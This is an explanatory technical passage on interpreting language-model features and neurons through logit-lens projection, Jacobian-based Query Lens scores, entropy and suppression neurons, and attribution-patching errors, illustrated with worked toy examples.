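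The clamp also creates situations that may never otherwise occur, because it forces the feature to be strong at every position in random prompts, most of which would not activate it. If a feature promotes "war" only in combination with some other feature, averaging over unrelated text will mostly hide that. A very high value of $m$ may also disrupt the model so much that the changes in its predictions reflect the disruption rather than the feature's usual effect.

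### From token scores to probabilities

A feature's direct contributions to the logits grow in proportion to its activation, but its effect on probabilities does not. With the stream at $(3, 0, 1)$ before the last MLP, different activations of the "war" feature would have these effects:

| Activation | Logit of "war" | Probability of "war" | Probability of "deal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 84% |
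| 1 | 2 | 24% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 71% | 26% |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 1% |

The first unit of activation adds about 20 percentage points to the probability of "war" and the second adds 46. The next two together add only 29, because the other tokens have little probability left. But each unit multiplies the odds of "war" against the other tokens by the same factor, $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The same activation can also affect the prediction a lot in one context and very little in another. If the stream were $(3, 0, 9)$, the feature would still have activation 2 and still raise the logit of "war" from 0 to 4. But "tariff" would have a logit of 9, so the probability of "war" would rise only from about 0.01 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A high score in the token list therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature ever changes the model's most likely next word.

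Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. In the example, a feature that writes $(5, 2.5, 5)$ raises all three logits by 5, so it leaves the prediction unchanged even though its scores look like strong promotion. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) therefore centres the unembedding so that each direction's scores average zero across the vocabulary. After centring, the "war" feature's scores of $(0, 2, 0)$ become roughly $(-0.67, 1.33, -0.67)$. The order is the same, but the zeros are now negative, which indicates mild suppression.

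Tokens also differ in the length of their unembedding rows. A feature that writes $(1, 1, 0)$ points equally towards "deal" and "war", but it scores 1 for "deal" and 2 for "war" because the row for "war" is twice as long. This difference is real, since the model computes its logits the same way. However, it causes problems for under-trained "glitch" tokens, which have vectors of extreme length. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) excludes known glitch tokens because the search for interpretable directions would otherwise be drawn towards them. Gurnee and colleagues use cosine similarity for their statistics, which removes the effect of length but no longer gives the actual change in logits.

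The final normalisation is harder to correct for. Layer normalisation, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}},$$

usually with learned weights for each dimension as well. The divisor depends on the whole stream, including everything that other features have written. The same contribution therefore moves the logits less when the rest of the stream is large. When a researcher normalises $d$ alone, the scores describe a stream that contains this feature and nothing else. Dividing every score by a common number doesn't change their order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes.

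A feature can change the prediction even when its score for every token is zero. Suppose the stream in the example has a fourth dimension that no token's unembedding row uses, and the model divides the stream by its root mean square, a simpler normalisation common in newer models. With the stream at $(3, 0, 1, 0)$, "deal" has a probability of about 70 per cent and "war" about 10. If a feature writes 6 into the fourth dimension, its projection is zero for every token, but the divisor more than doubles. This shrinks all the logits towards zero, so "deal" falls to 51 per cent and "war" rises to 21.

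Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron like this in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. Its weights were among the largest in the model, but its token scores varied less than those of any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at larger values, the divisor rose sharply and the predictions became less certain, while the ranking of the correct next token barely changed. They call it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of uncertainty in a distribution. Another neuron, one layer earlier, wrote in nearly the opposite direction and made predictions more certain. The researchers' conclusions about what the model uses these neurons for are tentative, because in some cases activating the entropy neuron more strongly made predictions more certain.

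### What the whole distribution adds to the top tokens

A list of 20 or 50 tokens covers very little of a vocabulary that may contain 50,000 or more. Researchers can describe the rest of the scores with a few statistics. If the scores $w_t$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over $V$ tokens, then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t - \mu}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t - \mu}{s}\right)^4 .$$

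Skewness is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and much larger when a few tokens have extreme scores. (Some researchers subtract the 3.)

With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a neuron that raises ten of them by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged has a skewness of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. If it lowers the ten tokens instead, the skewness becomes −9.8 and the kurtosis stays the same. A neuron that raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of only 1, but its standard deviation is ten times that of the first neuron.

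Gurnee and colleagues classify neurons by the variance, skewness and kurtosis of their effects on token logits. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skewness, such as one that raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness, such as one that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket. Partition neurons have high variance because they divide the vocabulary in two, for instance by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that do not.

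They found these classes while studying "universal" neurons, which are active on the same text in models trained from different random starting points. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model met their threshold for universality, but in the later layers almost all of those belonged to one of the three classes. Across all neurons in five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became steadily more common after about the middle layer, and suppression neurons became much more numerous in the final layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

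Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, report the same order across 11 models, but the numbers vary. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15 per cent of the neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25 per cent are suppression neurons, which they found surprisingly high. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the classes to models that run the same block of layers several times. Most of these models have such neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once, but one called Ouro has them in the repeated block. A neuron's class depends only on the weights, so it stays the same in every repetition.

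A list of the tokens a neuron affects can be misleading without the inputs that activate the neuron. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a set of tokens such as years, are active far more often when the next token does belong to that set. Their outputs alone might suggest that they activate where a year would be out of place. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

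Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the approach to SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most features had a roughly normal distribution of scores with a few outliers, and the positive outliers often formed a recognisable group of tokens. Other features had more unusual distributions. Bloom and Lin used Gurnee and colleagues' names for some of these, but defined them with slightly different statistics.

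| Class | Neurons, in Gurnee and colleagues | SAE features, in Bloom and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | high kurtosis, positive skewness | high skewness, moderate standard deviation |
| Suppression | high kurtosis, negative skewness | low kurtosis, negative skewness |
| Partition | high variance | high standard deviation, low kurtosis, positive skewness |
| Local context | not a separate class | high kurtosis, low standard deviation |

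The local context features mostly promote closing brackets or closing quotation marks. Bloom and Lin were unsure whether suppression features are a separate class or partition features that apply in narrower contexts. They did not set exact thresholds or count the features in each class, so their scheme works better for finding candidates to inspect than for measuring how common each class is.

The shape of a distribution does not identify the tokens that produce it, so Bloom and Lin adapted a test from genetics that checks whether a known set of genes is unusually active. They choose a set of tokens in advance, such as all tokens in capital letters, and rank the vocabulary by a feature's scores. Going down the ranking, they add to a running total for each token in the set and subtract from it for every other token. If the set's tokens are concentrated near the top, the total climbs early,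 and the feature gets a high enrichment score for that set.

This test can correct an impression from the top tokens. On its dashboard, feature 89 appeared to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters. The test indicated that it promotes all-capitals tokens in general. Its behaviour on real text was consistent with this, since it also improved the model's predictions before longer all-capitals tokens.

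The test's results depend on the quality of the token sets, however. The software had wrongly labelled words like "Viking" and "String" as verbs, so a feature that promotes verbs ending in "ing" seemed to miss some of them. Another feature scored much higher for boys' names than for girls' names, but "promotes boys' names" would have been a poor description. The tokens it promoted most were titles such as "Mr" and less common male names, and it was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin also left out the usual correction for running many tests at once, so a high score is only a reason to look at a feature more closely.

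Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to take a mixed neuron apart. They first checked that it tracks something meaningful. Earlier researchers had identified neurons that each promote one coherent concept. Compared with random neurons from the same layers, the median neuron of this kind was at the 90th percentile of kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B. Their method, ROTATE, therefore starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a vector $v$ that points in a similar direction but has more extreme token scores. It minimises

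$$-\lambda \log\!\left(1 + \text{Kurt}(Uv)\right) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $\text{Kurt}$ is the kurtosis minus 3. Once it has found one such vector, it masks that vector's strongest tokens and searches again.

To test the results on the output side, they removed one of these vectors from a neuron's output weights and inserted the remainder into a prompt that leads the model to name whatever the inserted vector represents. The removed vector's tokens appeared 87 to 90 per cent less often. When they removed a different vector from the same neuron, those tokens became 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average, with wide variation. So a neuron's output can contain several separable groups of tokens. But the groups don't activate separately, since an active neuron adds its entire output vector. The artificial prompt also doesn't show how much each group matters in ordinary text.

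### Unclear lists in early layers

Projection treats a feature's output as if it reached the unembedding unchanged and had no other purpose. This is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model. An early feature's output also stays in the residual stream, but it may mainly serve as input to later layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe a layer-4 neuron that acts on an attention head in the next layer. When the neuron is active, the head directs more of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which contributes almost nothing, so the head's output shrinks. A neuron can do this without promoting any coherent set of words.

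The evidence on depth fits this account. Prediction neurons become common only in the second half of the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions by amplifying the described feature in a model, then asking a language model which of three sets of texts that model had produced. Descriptions based on projection did worse for features in early layers and gradually improved with depth.

Some early features have clean, informative lists, though, which might suggest that the others are just poor features. For one feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' description from the projected tokens refers to storytelling genres, especially horror and suspense. Their description from the feature's activating examples was similar, and both descriptions passed tests of its inputs and outputs.

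But a clean list can also reflect the current token instead of a prediction. Gemma-2 and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A feature that only records that the current word is "horror" may therefore write something close to that word's embedding. Projecting it will then put "horror" near the top of the list, even though "horror" rarely follows itself. Bloom and Lin encountered this uncertainty with a GPT-2 feature that promotes girls' names. The feature is especially active on "ole" when that token completes "Carole", so the names in its list could be predictions or could reflect the name the model has just read.

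Untied embeddings reduce this problem but may not remove it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that many neurons in early and middle layers write a direction similar to the one they detect. The model may use these neurons to add related concepts to a word it has just read, although that explanation still needs testing by removing the neurons. Whether or not it is right, a feature's token list could be coherent and still describe the input. The description of the horror feature has support beyond its token list, because it also matched what the model wrote when researchers amplified the feature. For similar reasons, Avrahamy and colleagues choose layers carefully. They analyse layers 4 and 18 in Gemma-2, where tied embeddings make an early projection geometrically valid, but only layers 18 and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even a geometrically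 valid projection may list tokens that the feature reads.

Features that respond to a single language make the effect of depth easier to see, because what activates them is already known. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for such features in Llama 3.2 1B, using SAEs trained on the output of each MLP. They measured how often each feature was active in 15 languages, and rescaled the frequencies to sum to 1. From these shares $p_k$ they computed the entropy

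$$-\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k ,$$

which is 0 for a feature that is active in one language only and about 2.7 for one that is equally active in all of them. They also required a feature to be active in at least 98 per cent of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other. Of about two million features, 540 qualified.

When Andrylie and colleagues multiplied these features by the unembedding, those from shallow layers tended to give generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages. In deeper layers, the tokens increasingly came from the feature's own language. Most of the 540 features were in the middle and late layers, so there were fewer shallow ones to compare. But the features were selected by the same rule at every depth, so the generic tokens in shallow layers are not simply a result of features responding to many languages. Andrylie and colleagues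 relate the change to the view that early layers convert text into a representation shared between languages and late layers turn it back into the words of one. If so, a shallow feature can reliably detect a language many layers before the unembedding can map its output to that language's words.

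## Following a feature's effect through the later layers

A feature changes what later layers compute, and those changes may affect the prediction more than the feature's own contribution does. To account for them, researchers calculate how a small change at one layer affects the layers after it.

### Direct and indirect effects

Take a feature with activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$. If its activation rises by a small amount $\Delta a$, the residual stream changes by $\Delta a\,d$. The next block receives the stream $h$ and adds its output $R(h)$. If $h$ changes by a small vector $\delta$, the stream above the block changes by

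$$\delta + R(h+\delta) - R(h) \approx \delta + J\delta = (I + J)\,\delta .$$

Here $J$ is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The term $\delta$ is the original change carried forward in the stream, and $J\delta$ is the block's response to it.

Every later block multiplies the change by another factor of this kind. With $n$ blocks between the feature and the unembedding, Lee and colleagues write the derivative of the logits $y$ as

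$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = U\,(I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_1)\,d ,$$

leaving out the final normalisation. For two blocks, this multiplies out to

$$U d + U J_1 d + U J_2 d + U J_2 J_1 d .$$

The term $Ud$ is the direct effect and the only term the logit lens includes. The other three terms make up the indirect effect. In two of them, a single block responds to the feature, and in the third, the second block responds to the first block's response. The number of terms doubles with every block, so a feature halfway up GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of two blocks each, has 12 blocks above it and 4,096 terms.

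The formula as written covers a single token position, so it leaves out anything that attention carries to later positions. A feature can also change where attention heads attend. To examine this, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies a feature's normalised decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. The query result indicates how the feature changes which earlier positions its own position attends to, and the key result indicates how it changes the attention its position receives from later ones. Liu and Deng found that features' involvement in attention, measured this way, peaks in the middle layers.

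### The example with one more layer

In the three-token example, the feature has activation 2 and decoder direction $(0, 1, 0)$, and it turns the stream $(3, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. Suppose the model has one more layer, which adds $(0, -0.5, 2)$ for each unit of the decoder direction, and for simplicity its output depends on nothing else. At activation 2 the layer adds $(0, -1, 4)$, so the final stream is $(3, 1, 5)$.

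| Token | Logit without the feature | Logit with the direct effect only | Logit with the later layer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| deal | 3 (84%) | 3 (26%) | 3 (11%) |
| war | 0 (4%) | 4 (71%) | 2 (4%) |
| tariff | 1 (11%) | 1 (4%) | 5 (84%) |

The direct reading gave +4 for "war" and 0 for "tariff", but the total effect is +2 for "war" and +4 for "tariff". The model's most likely next token is now "tariff". Although the logit for "war" rose by 2, its probability is the same as it was without the feature, because the larger rise in the logit for "tariff" cancels the gain.

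Per unit of activation, the feature's token scores change from $(0, 2, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 2)$. The label "war" would fit the feature's decoder direction but misdescribe its main effect on the model's predictions.

### From the feature back to the input

The same reasoning works towards the input. A feature's pre-activation $p$, its value before the SAE's nonlinearity, is the inner product of the encoder direction $e$ with the stream, plus a constant. If the token embedding at that position changes by a small vector $\Delta x$, each of the $m$ blocks between the embedding and the feature multiplies the change by its own factor:

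$$\Delta p \approx e^{\top} (I + J_m)\cdots(I + J_1)\,\Delta x .$$

Replacing $\Delta x$ with a token's embedding in the formula gives that token's score as an input. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply the encoder direction by the embedding matrix, which leaves out every Jacobian. This omits little for a feature in the first MLP, which follows only one attention block, but it omits more with each later layer.

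The example also extends to the input side. Suppose the embedding of "deal" is $(1, 0, 0)$ and that of "summit", a word that can appear in this toy model's input but not its output, is $(0, 0, 1)$. An earlier layer adds 3 times the third dimension to the first. The prompt ends in "summit", so the stream becomes $(3, 0, 1)$, as before. The encoder direction $(1, 0, 0)$ alone gives "deal" a score of 1 and "summit" a score of 0. Including the earlier layer changes the direction to $(1, 0, 3)$, which gives "deal" a score of 1 and "summit" a score of 3. These scores match the model's behavior, since after the feature's bias of −1, its activation is 2 on "summit" and 0 on "deal".

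Lee and colleagues use the pre-activation because many SAEs set weak activations to exactly zero. A small change to the input leaves an inactive feature at zero, so the derivative of its activation is also zero and doesn't show what would activate the feature. In a Top-k SAE, however, a higher pre-activation doesn't guarantee that the feature activates.

### Query Lens

Lee and colleagues' method, Query Lens, turns these two derivatives into two token lists. The value variant starts from the decoder direction, carries it through the later layers to the unembedding and lists the 25 tokens with the highest scores. The key variant starts from the encoder direction and goes back through the earlier layers to the embeddings.

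For the key variant they also change how they score tokens. A real prompt already has some token $x$ at the position in question, so they ask which replacement would raise the pre-activation most. They subtract the current token's embedding from that of each candidate $t$ and scale the difference to length 1:

$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{x_t - x}{\lVert x_t - x \rVert_2} .$$

If the current token in the example is "deal", replacing it with "summit" shifts the embedding by $(-1, 0, 1)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. The score of "summit" is then $(-1 + 3)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. Dividing by the length of the shift keeps a token from scoring highest just because its embedding is long.

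Lee and colleagues compute the score by carrying a single vector $u$ through the layers, replacing it at each block with $u + Ju$. Automatic differentiation supplies $Ju$ directly, so they never build the Jacobian $J$, which has as many rows and columns as the stream has dimensions. The whole score takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through those layers, and it includes all of the terms in the expansion.

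The Jacobians depend on the text the model is processing. Jacobians from one prompt can help trace a single prediction, but Lee and colleagues want a general description of each feature, so they use 1,024 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile. (Other researchers average the Jacobians over a corpus to obtain one fixed lens for every vector.) Most of the Pile text does not activate any given feature. The Qwen SAE in their experiments, for example, has about 100 of its roughly 32,000 features active at a time, so an average feature is inactive on more than 99 per cent of tokens. The value variant therefore mainly measures how later layers would respond if the feature appeared in ordinary text, which may differ from how they respond where it is active.

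They tested the method on SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-3-270M, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B. They sampled 100 features per layer, using every layer of GPT-2 Small and four layers of each of the other models. Other researchers use the terms "input score" and "output score" for different measures than the ones used here.

The input score is based on at least 20 sentences that activate the feature. It is the share of the most strongly activating tokens, one from each sentence, that appear in the method's list of 25. If the tokens were "deal", "deals", "treaty" and "Monday" and the list contained the first three, the score would be 75 per cent.

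To compute the output score, they clamp the feature while the model continues 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They choose the clamp's strength so that it changes the next-token distribution by a set amount, and average over two such amounts. They then take the 25 tokens that rise furthest in the ranking of likely next tokens. The score is the share of those tokens that appear in the method's list.

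The baselines include direct readings of the encoder and decoder directions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token change. Lee and colleagues ran token change with the feature clamped at 1, 5 and 10, and the table gives its best result in each case.

| Model | Input: direct encoder reading | Input: token change | Input: Query Lens, key | Output: direct decoder reading | Output: token change | Output: Query Lens, value |
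|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 31.5% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 9.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 14.5% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 9.4% |

Two further baselines scored lower than Query Lens on every measure. A fitted lens scored about the same as the direct decoder reading. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lens being trained on whole stream vectors, which are quite different from a single feature's direction. The other baseline compares the logits with and without the feature on the sampled text. Its output score on GPT-2 was only 5.7 per cent, probably because most features are inactive on most of that text, so removing them there changes nothing.

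The gains on the input side are large, but they combine two changes. The direct encoder reading leaves out both the earlier layers and the substitution step, scoring tokens by their plain embeddings. The rise from 7.8 to 39.3 per cent on GPT-2 therefore doesn't show how much the earlier layers contributed. The test sentences also come from each feature's strongest activations, so a high input score is little evidence about the weaker ones.

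On the output side, the comparison is cleaner because both methods use the same unembedding, but the gain is much smaller. The confidence intervals for Query Lens and the direct reading are clearly separated on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-270M but overlap on the other two models. Overlap is a crude test here, because both methods describe the same features.

Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rate how closely each list kept to a single theme, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating for the output lists, which measures coherence but not accuracy, rose from 4.9 to 6.0 on GPT-2 and from 5.1 to 7.0 on Qwen.

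### What a score of 15 per cent means

An output score of 15.2 per cent means about 3.8 of the 25 tokens in the list are among the 25 that clamping promotes most. The direct reading matches about 3.1. Including all the later layers therefore adds less than one correct token per feature on average. On Gemma-3-4B with a dictionary of 65,000 features, Query Lens scores 3.5 per cent, which is fewer than one of the 25 tokens.

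These results are still far better than chance, since a random list from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would score around 0.05 per cent. But most tokens in a typical list are not among those that rise furthest when researchers amplify the feature.

Some of the mismatch comes from how the reference list ranks tokens. Lee and colleagues measure each token's rise in rank as a share of the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token that moves from rank 30,000 to rank 20,000 rises by 20 percentage points, while one that moves from rank 100 to rank 1 rises by only 0.2, even though it has become the model's most likely next token. The reference list therefore favours tokens that started out unlikely and may leave out those the amplified model outputs, so a method that predicted every logit change perfectly could still score well below 100 per cent.

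The results for token change support the same conclusion. Token change is also a clamping experiment on the same features, but on GPT-2 it recovers only 13.6 per cent of the reference list, or about 3.4 of the 25 tokens. It differs from the reference experiment in its prompts, in the strength of the clamp and in ranking tokens by logit. Since the two experiments agree on so few tokens, a low score can't be due entirely to the derivative. There may be no single list of 25 tokens that a feature promotes in every context.

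The value variant's lists also match a feature's inputs surprisingly well. On GPT-2 their input score is 26.4 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for the direct encoder reading. So a GPT-2 feature's output list often includes words that activate it, which fits the earlier finding that some clean lists describe the token the model has just read. The key variant's lists match outputs poorly, with an output score of only 2.0 per cent.

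Transcoders show much less of this. The value variant has an input score of 1.5 per cent on transcoders for Qwen-3-1.7B, compared with 11.7 per cent on the Qwen SAE. The comparison is rough because the two dictionaries belong to different versions of the model, but it fits the difference in how researchers train the two kinds of dictionary. Query Lens otherwise behaves much as it does on SAEs. The key variant scores highest on inputs at all three model sizes tested, and the value variant scores highest on outputs except on the largest model, where token change scores slightly higher.

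### When the later layers add more noise than signal

Input scores fall as features get further from the model's input, and output scores fall as they get further from its output. Query Lens's advantage over the direct reading grows with these distances because the direct reading leaves out more layers.

Liu and Deng found a matching pattern in the direct readings of Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings. They measured the share of features whose ten highest-scoring tokens were similar to one another and whose scores were concentrated on few tokens. For the decoder reading, this share was almost zero in the first layers and passed 50 per cent in the last. For the encoder reading, it was high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. The exact percentages depend on the thresholds they chose, but the trend across layers changed little when they varied them.

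They also tested whether a coherent list predicts a real effect. They paired features that had coherent lists with features of similar size from the same layer that did not, then removed each feature separately on the prompts that activated it most. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature with the coherent list changed the logit of its top token more. So a direct reading can be informative when it yields a clear list, even though it leaves out the later layers.

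Lee and colleagues compared three levels of detail on 100 features from each of four layers of Gemma-3-1B. The simplest includes only the direct effect. The intermediate level adds each later block's response to the feature, but not the blocks' responses to one another. The third is the full product. The table gives output scores, and its last two columns give the relative variance, which measures how much the result changes from one text to another (0 for no change, 1 for almost nothing in common).

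| Layer | Direct effect only | With single-block responses | Full product | Variance, single-block | Variance, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

For features at layer 7, including the later layers is essential. At layer 22, close to the end of the model, the direct reading does best and the full product does worst. With 100 features per layer, differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but the larger pattern fits Lee and colleagues' explanation that later layers respond differently to different texts, so including them adds noise as well as information. Near the end of the model, the direct effect already accounts for most of the outcome, and the added noise outweighs the added information.

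They also show why the full product is noisier than the intermediate version by treating each block's Jacobian as a single random number. Suppose these numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Over 10 blocks, the variance of the sum $1 + \sum J_k$ is 1.0, while the variance of the product $\prod(1 + J_k)$ is $1.1^{10} - 1$, or about 1.6. Over 30 blocks, the variances are 3.0 and about 16.4. Real Jacobians are matrices and are not independent, so this example only illustrates how the noise compounds.

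No version was best for every feature. Choosing the best of the three for each feature would have scored between 1.3 and 3.2 points higher than using the best single version for a whole layer. Lee and colleagues leave open how to make that choice without already knowing the answer.

A feature's token list may be reproducible and still be a poor guide to what the feature does on a particular prompt. The researchers ran Query Lens on three separate samples of the Pile for GPT-2 and found that the three lists for a feature were nearly the same. The overlap, which is the number of tokens in all three lists divided by the number in at least one, was 0.89 for the value variant. Three lists of 25 would have that overlap if they shared 24 tokens. An average over thousands of tokens can be this stable even when the individual results vary widely. The relative variance, also 0.89, means that the average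 direction accounts for only 11 per cent of the squared length of a typical result.

### Derivatives and finite changes

Query Lens estimates the effect of a very slight increase in a feature's activation, while clamping and removal measure the effect of a change of definite size. On a graph of a logit against the activation, Query Lens estimates the slope at one point, and clamping and removal measure the rise or fall between two points. If the graph is a straight line, multiplying the slope by the change in activation gives the same rise or fall.

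The example can show how they come apart. Suppose the feature has activation 2, and the later layer's contribution to the "tariff" logit depends on the activation $a$ in one of three ways:

| Later layer's contribution to "tariff" | Derivative at 2 | Removing the feature (2 → 0) | Clamping it (2 → 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 2 | −4 | +16 |
| $2a$, but at most 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| nothing up to $a = 4$, then $a - 4$ | 0 | 0 | +6 |

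In the second row, the response is saturated. The feature is responsible for 3 points of the logit, but the derivative and the clamp don't detect this because increasing the activation further doesn't change the logit. In the third row, the clamp produces an effect that would never occur in ordinary text if the activation always stayed below 4. Removal correctly measures what the feature contributed on this text, but it can't show what the feature would do if it were stronger.

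Normalisation causes a smoother kind of saturation. If one feature makes up nearly the whole residual stream, increasing it slightly barely changes the normalised vector, although removing it would change that vector almost completely.

Attention can saturate too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that an attention weight $\alpha$ close to zero becomes large only once its attention score has risen by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, the score must rise by 6.9. The derivative at the starting point predicts that this would increase the weight to about 0.008, but the softmax would increase it to about 0.5. How often this matters depends on the intervention. When the researchers replaced the model's whole state at one point with its state from another prompt, about 90 per cent of the effect remained with the attention weights frozen. In contrast, directions trained to change the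 answer acted largely through those weights.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied such errors in attribution patching, which uses a derivative to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt. They found that, besides failing when attention is saturated, the method can miss an important component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if a feature's direct effect on "war" is +4 and its indirect effect is −3.9, the total is +0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 3 per cent would change the total to about −0.02. In one of the worst cases they found, the direct effect was 12 times as large as the total. They reduced the problem by blocking the derivative through one later layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, because the effects seldom cancel in all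 of them.

The size of the error also depends on how strongly the whole later network bends the response. For a component with activation vector $h$ and a change $\delta$, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the effect on an output measure $M$ as

$$M(h + \delta) - M(h) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the usual estimate and the second corrects for curvature. If a logit equals $a^2$ and the activation is 2, its derivative is 4, so the first term predicts that removing the feature will lower the logit by 8. The curvature term adds back 4, which gives the correct fall of 4.

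Across 14 combinations of model and task, they found that the uncorrected estimate was off by between 7 and 69 per cent. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a share of the range of true effects. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost useless for predicting these errors. Most of the curvature came from the layers after the component. On a name-completion task with GPT-2, they cut the error from 18 to 3 per cent by splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one. On factual recall with Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure only cut the error from 53 to 49 per cent. These figures are mainly for attention heads, so they don't give the error of Query Lens on SAE features, but the two methods rely on the same kind of approximation.

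Researchers face a version of this problem whenever they use a derivative to predict the results of steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) applies the approximation to later features instead of tokens. Adding $\alpha\,d$ to the stream should change the activation of a later feature $j$ by about $\alpha\,\nabla\phi_j \cdot d$, where $\phi_j$ is that activation as a function of the stream. The researchers use this formula only to choose statistics that might predict side effects, and then test them by experiment.

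Large interventions can take a model well outside the range where the slope is informative. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that steering a feature for coffee's effects on health worked well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. A finite change measured at one of those strengths would be a poor guide to the others. Token change has the same weakness in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On GPT-2, its output score was highest with a clamp of 1, but on Gemma-3-270M a clamp of 1 scored only 5.9 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent at a clamp of 10.

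### The Subspace Channel Hypothesis

Lee and colleagues noticed that layers respond very differently to the same feature, even though they all receive the same direction. To explain this, they propose the Subspace Channel Hypothesis, in which each layer reads features through its own small set of dimensions, called a channel, and responds only to the part of a decoder direction that falls within that channel.

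The later layer in the three-token example reads only the second dimension, so whatever a feature writes into the other two has no effect on the layer's output. That output is in a different direction, $(0, -0.5, 2)$.

To test the hypothesis on GPT-2 Small, Lee and colleagues sampled 1,000 decoder directions $d$ from the SAE at each layer. For every later layer $k$, they calculated the response $J_k d$. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier layer $\ell$ and a later layer $k$, they then fitted a matrix $W_{\ell \to k}$ that predicts the response from the direction:

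$$J_k d \approx W_{\ell \to k}\, d .$$

They restricted each matrix to rank 64, so it can use only 64 independent dimensions of GPT-2's 768. On directions they had held out from the fitting, the matrices explained 57 per cent of the squared size of the responses.

They next compared the matrices in pairs. Each matrix has a column space, the set of all vectors it can produce. If the columns of $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such spaces, the overlap is

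$$\frac{1}{64}\,\lVert Q_i^{\top} Q_j \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random spaces of this size would have an average overlap of $64/768$, or about 0.08.

Matrices with the same later layer had an average overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.15 for matrices with different later layers. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the later-layer labels 10,000 times, they almost never found a gap as large. For a fixed earlier layer, the overlap also declined as the two later layers got further apart.

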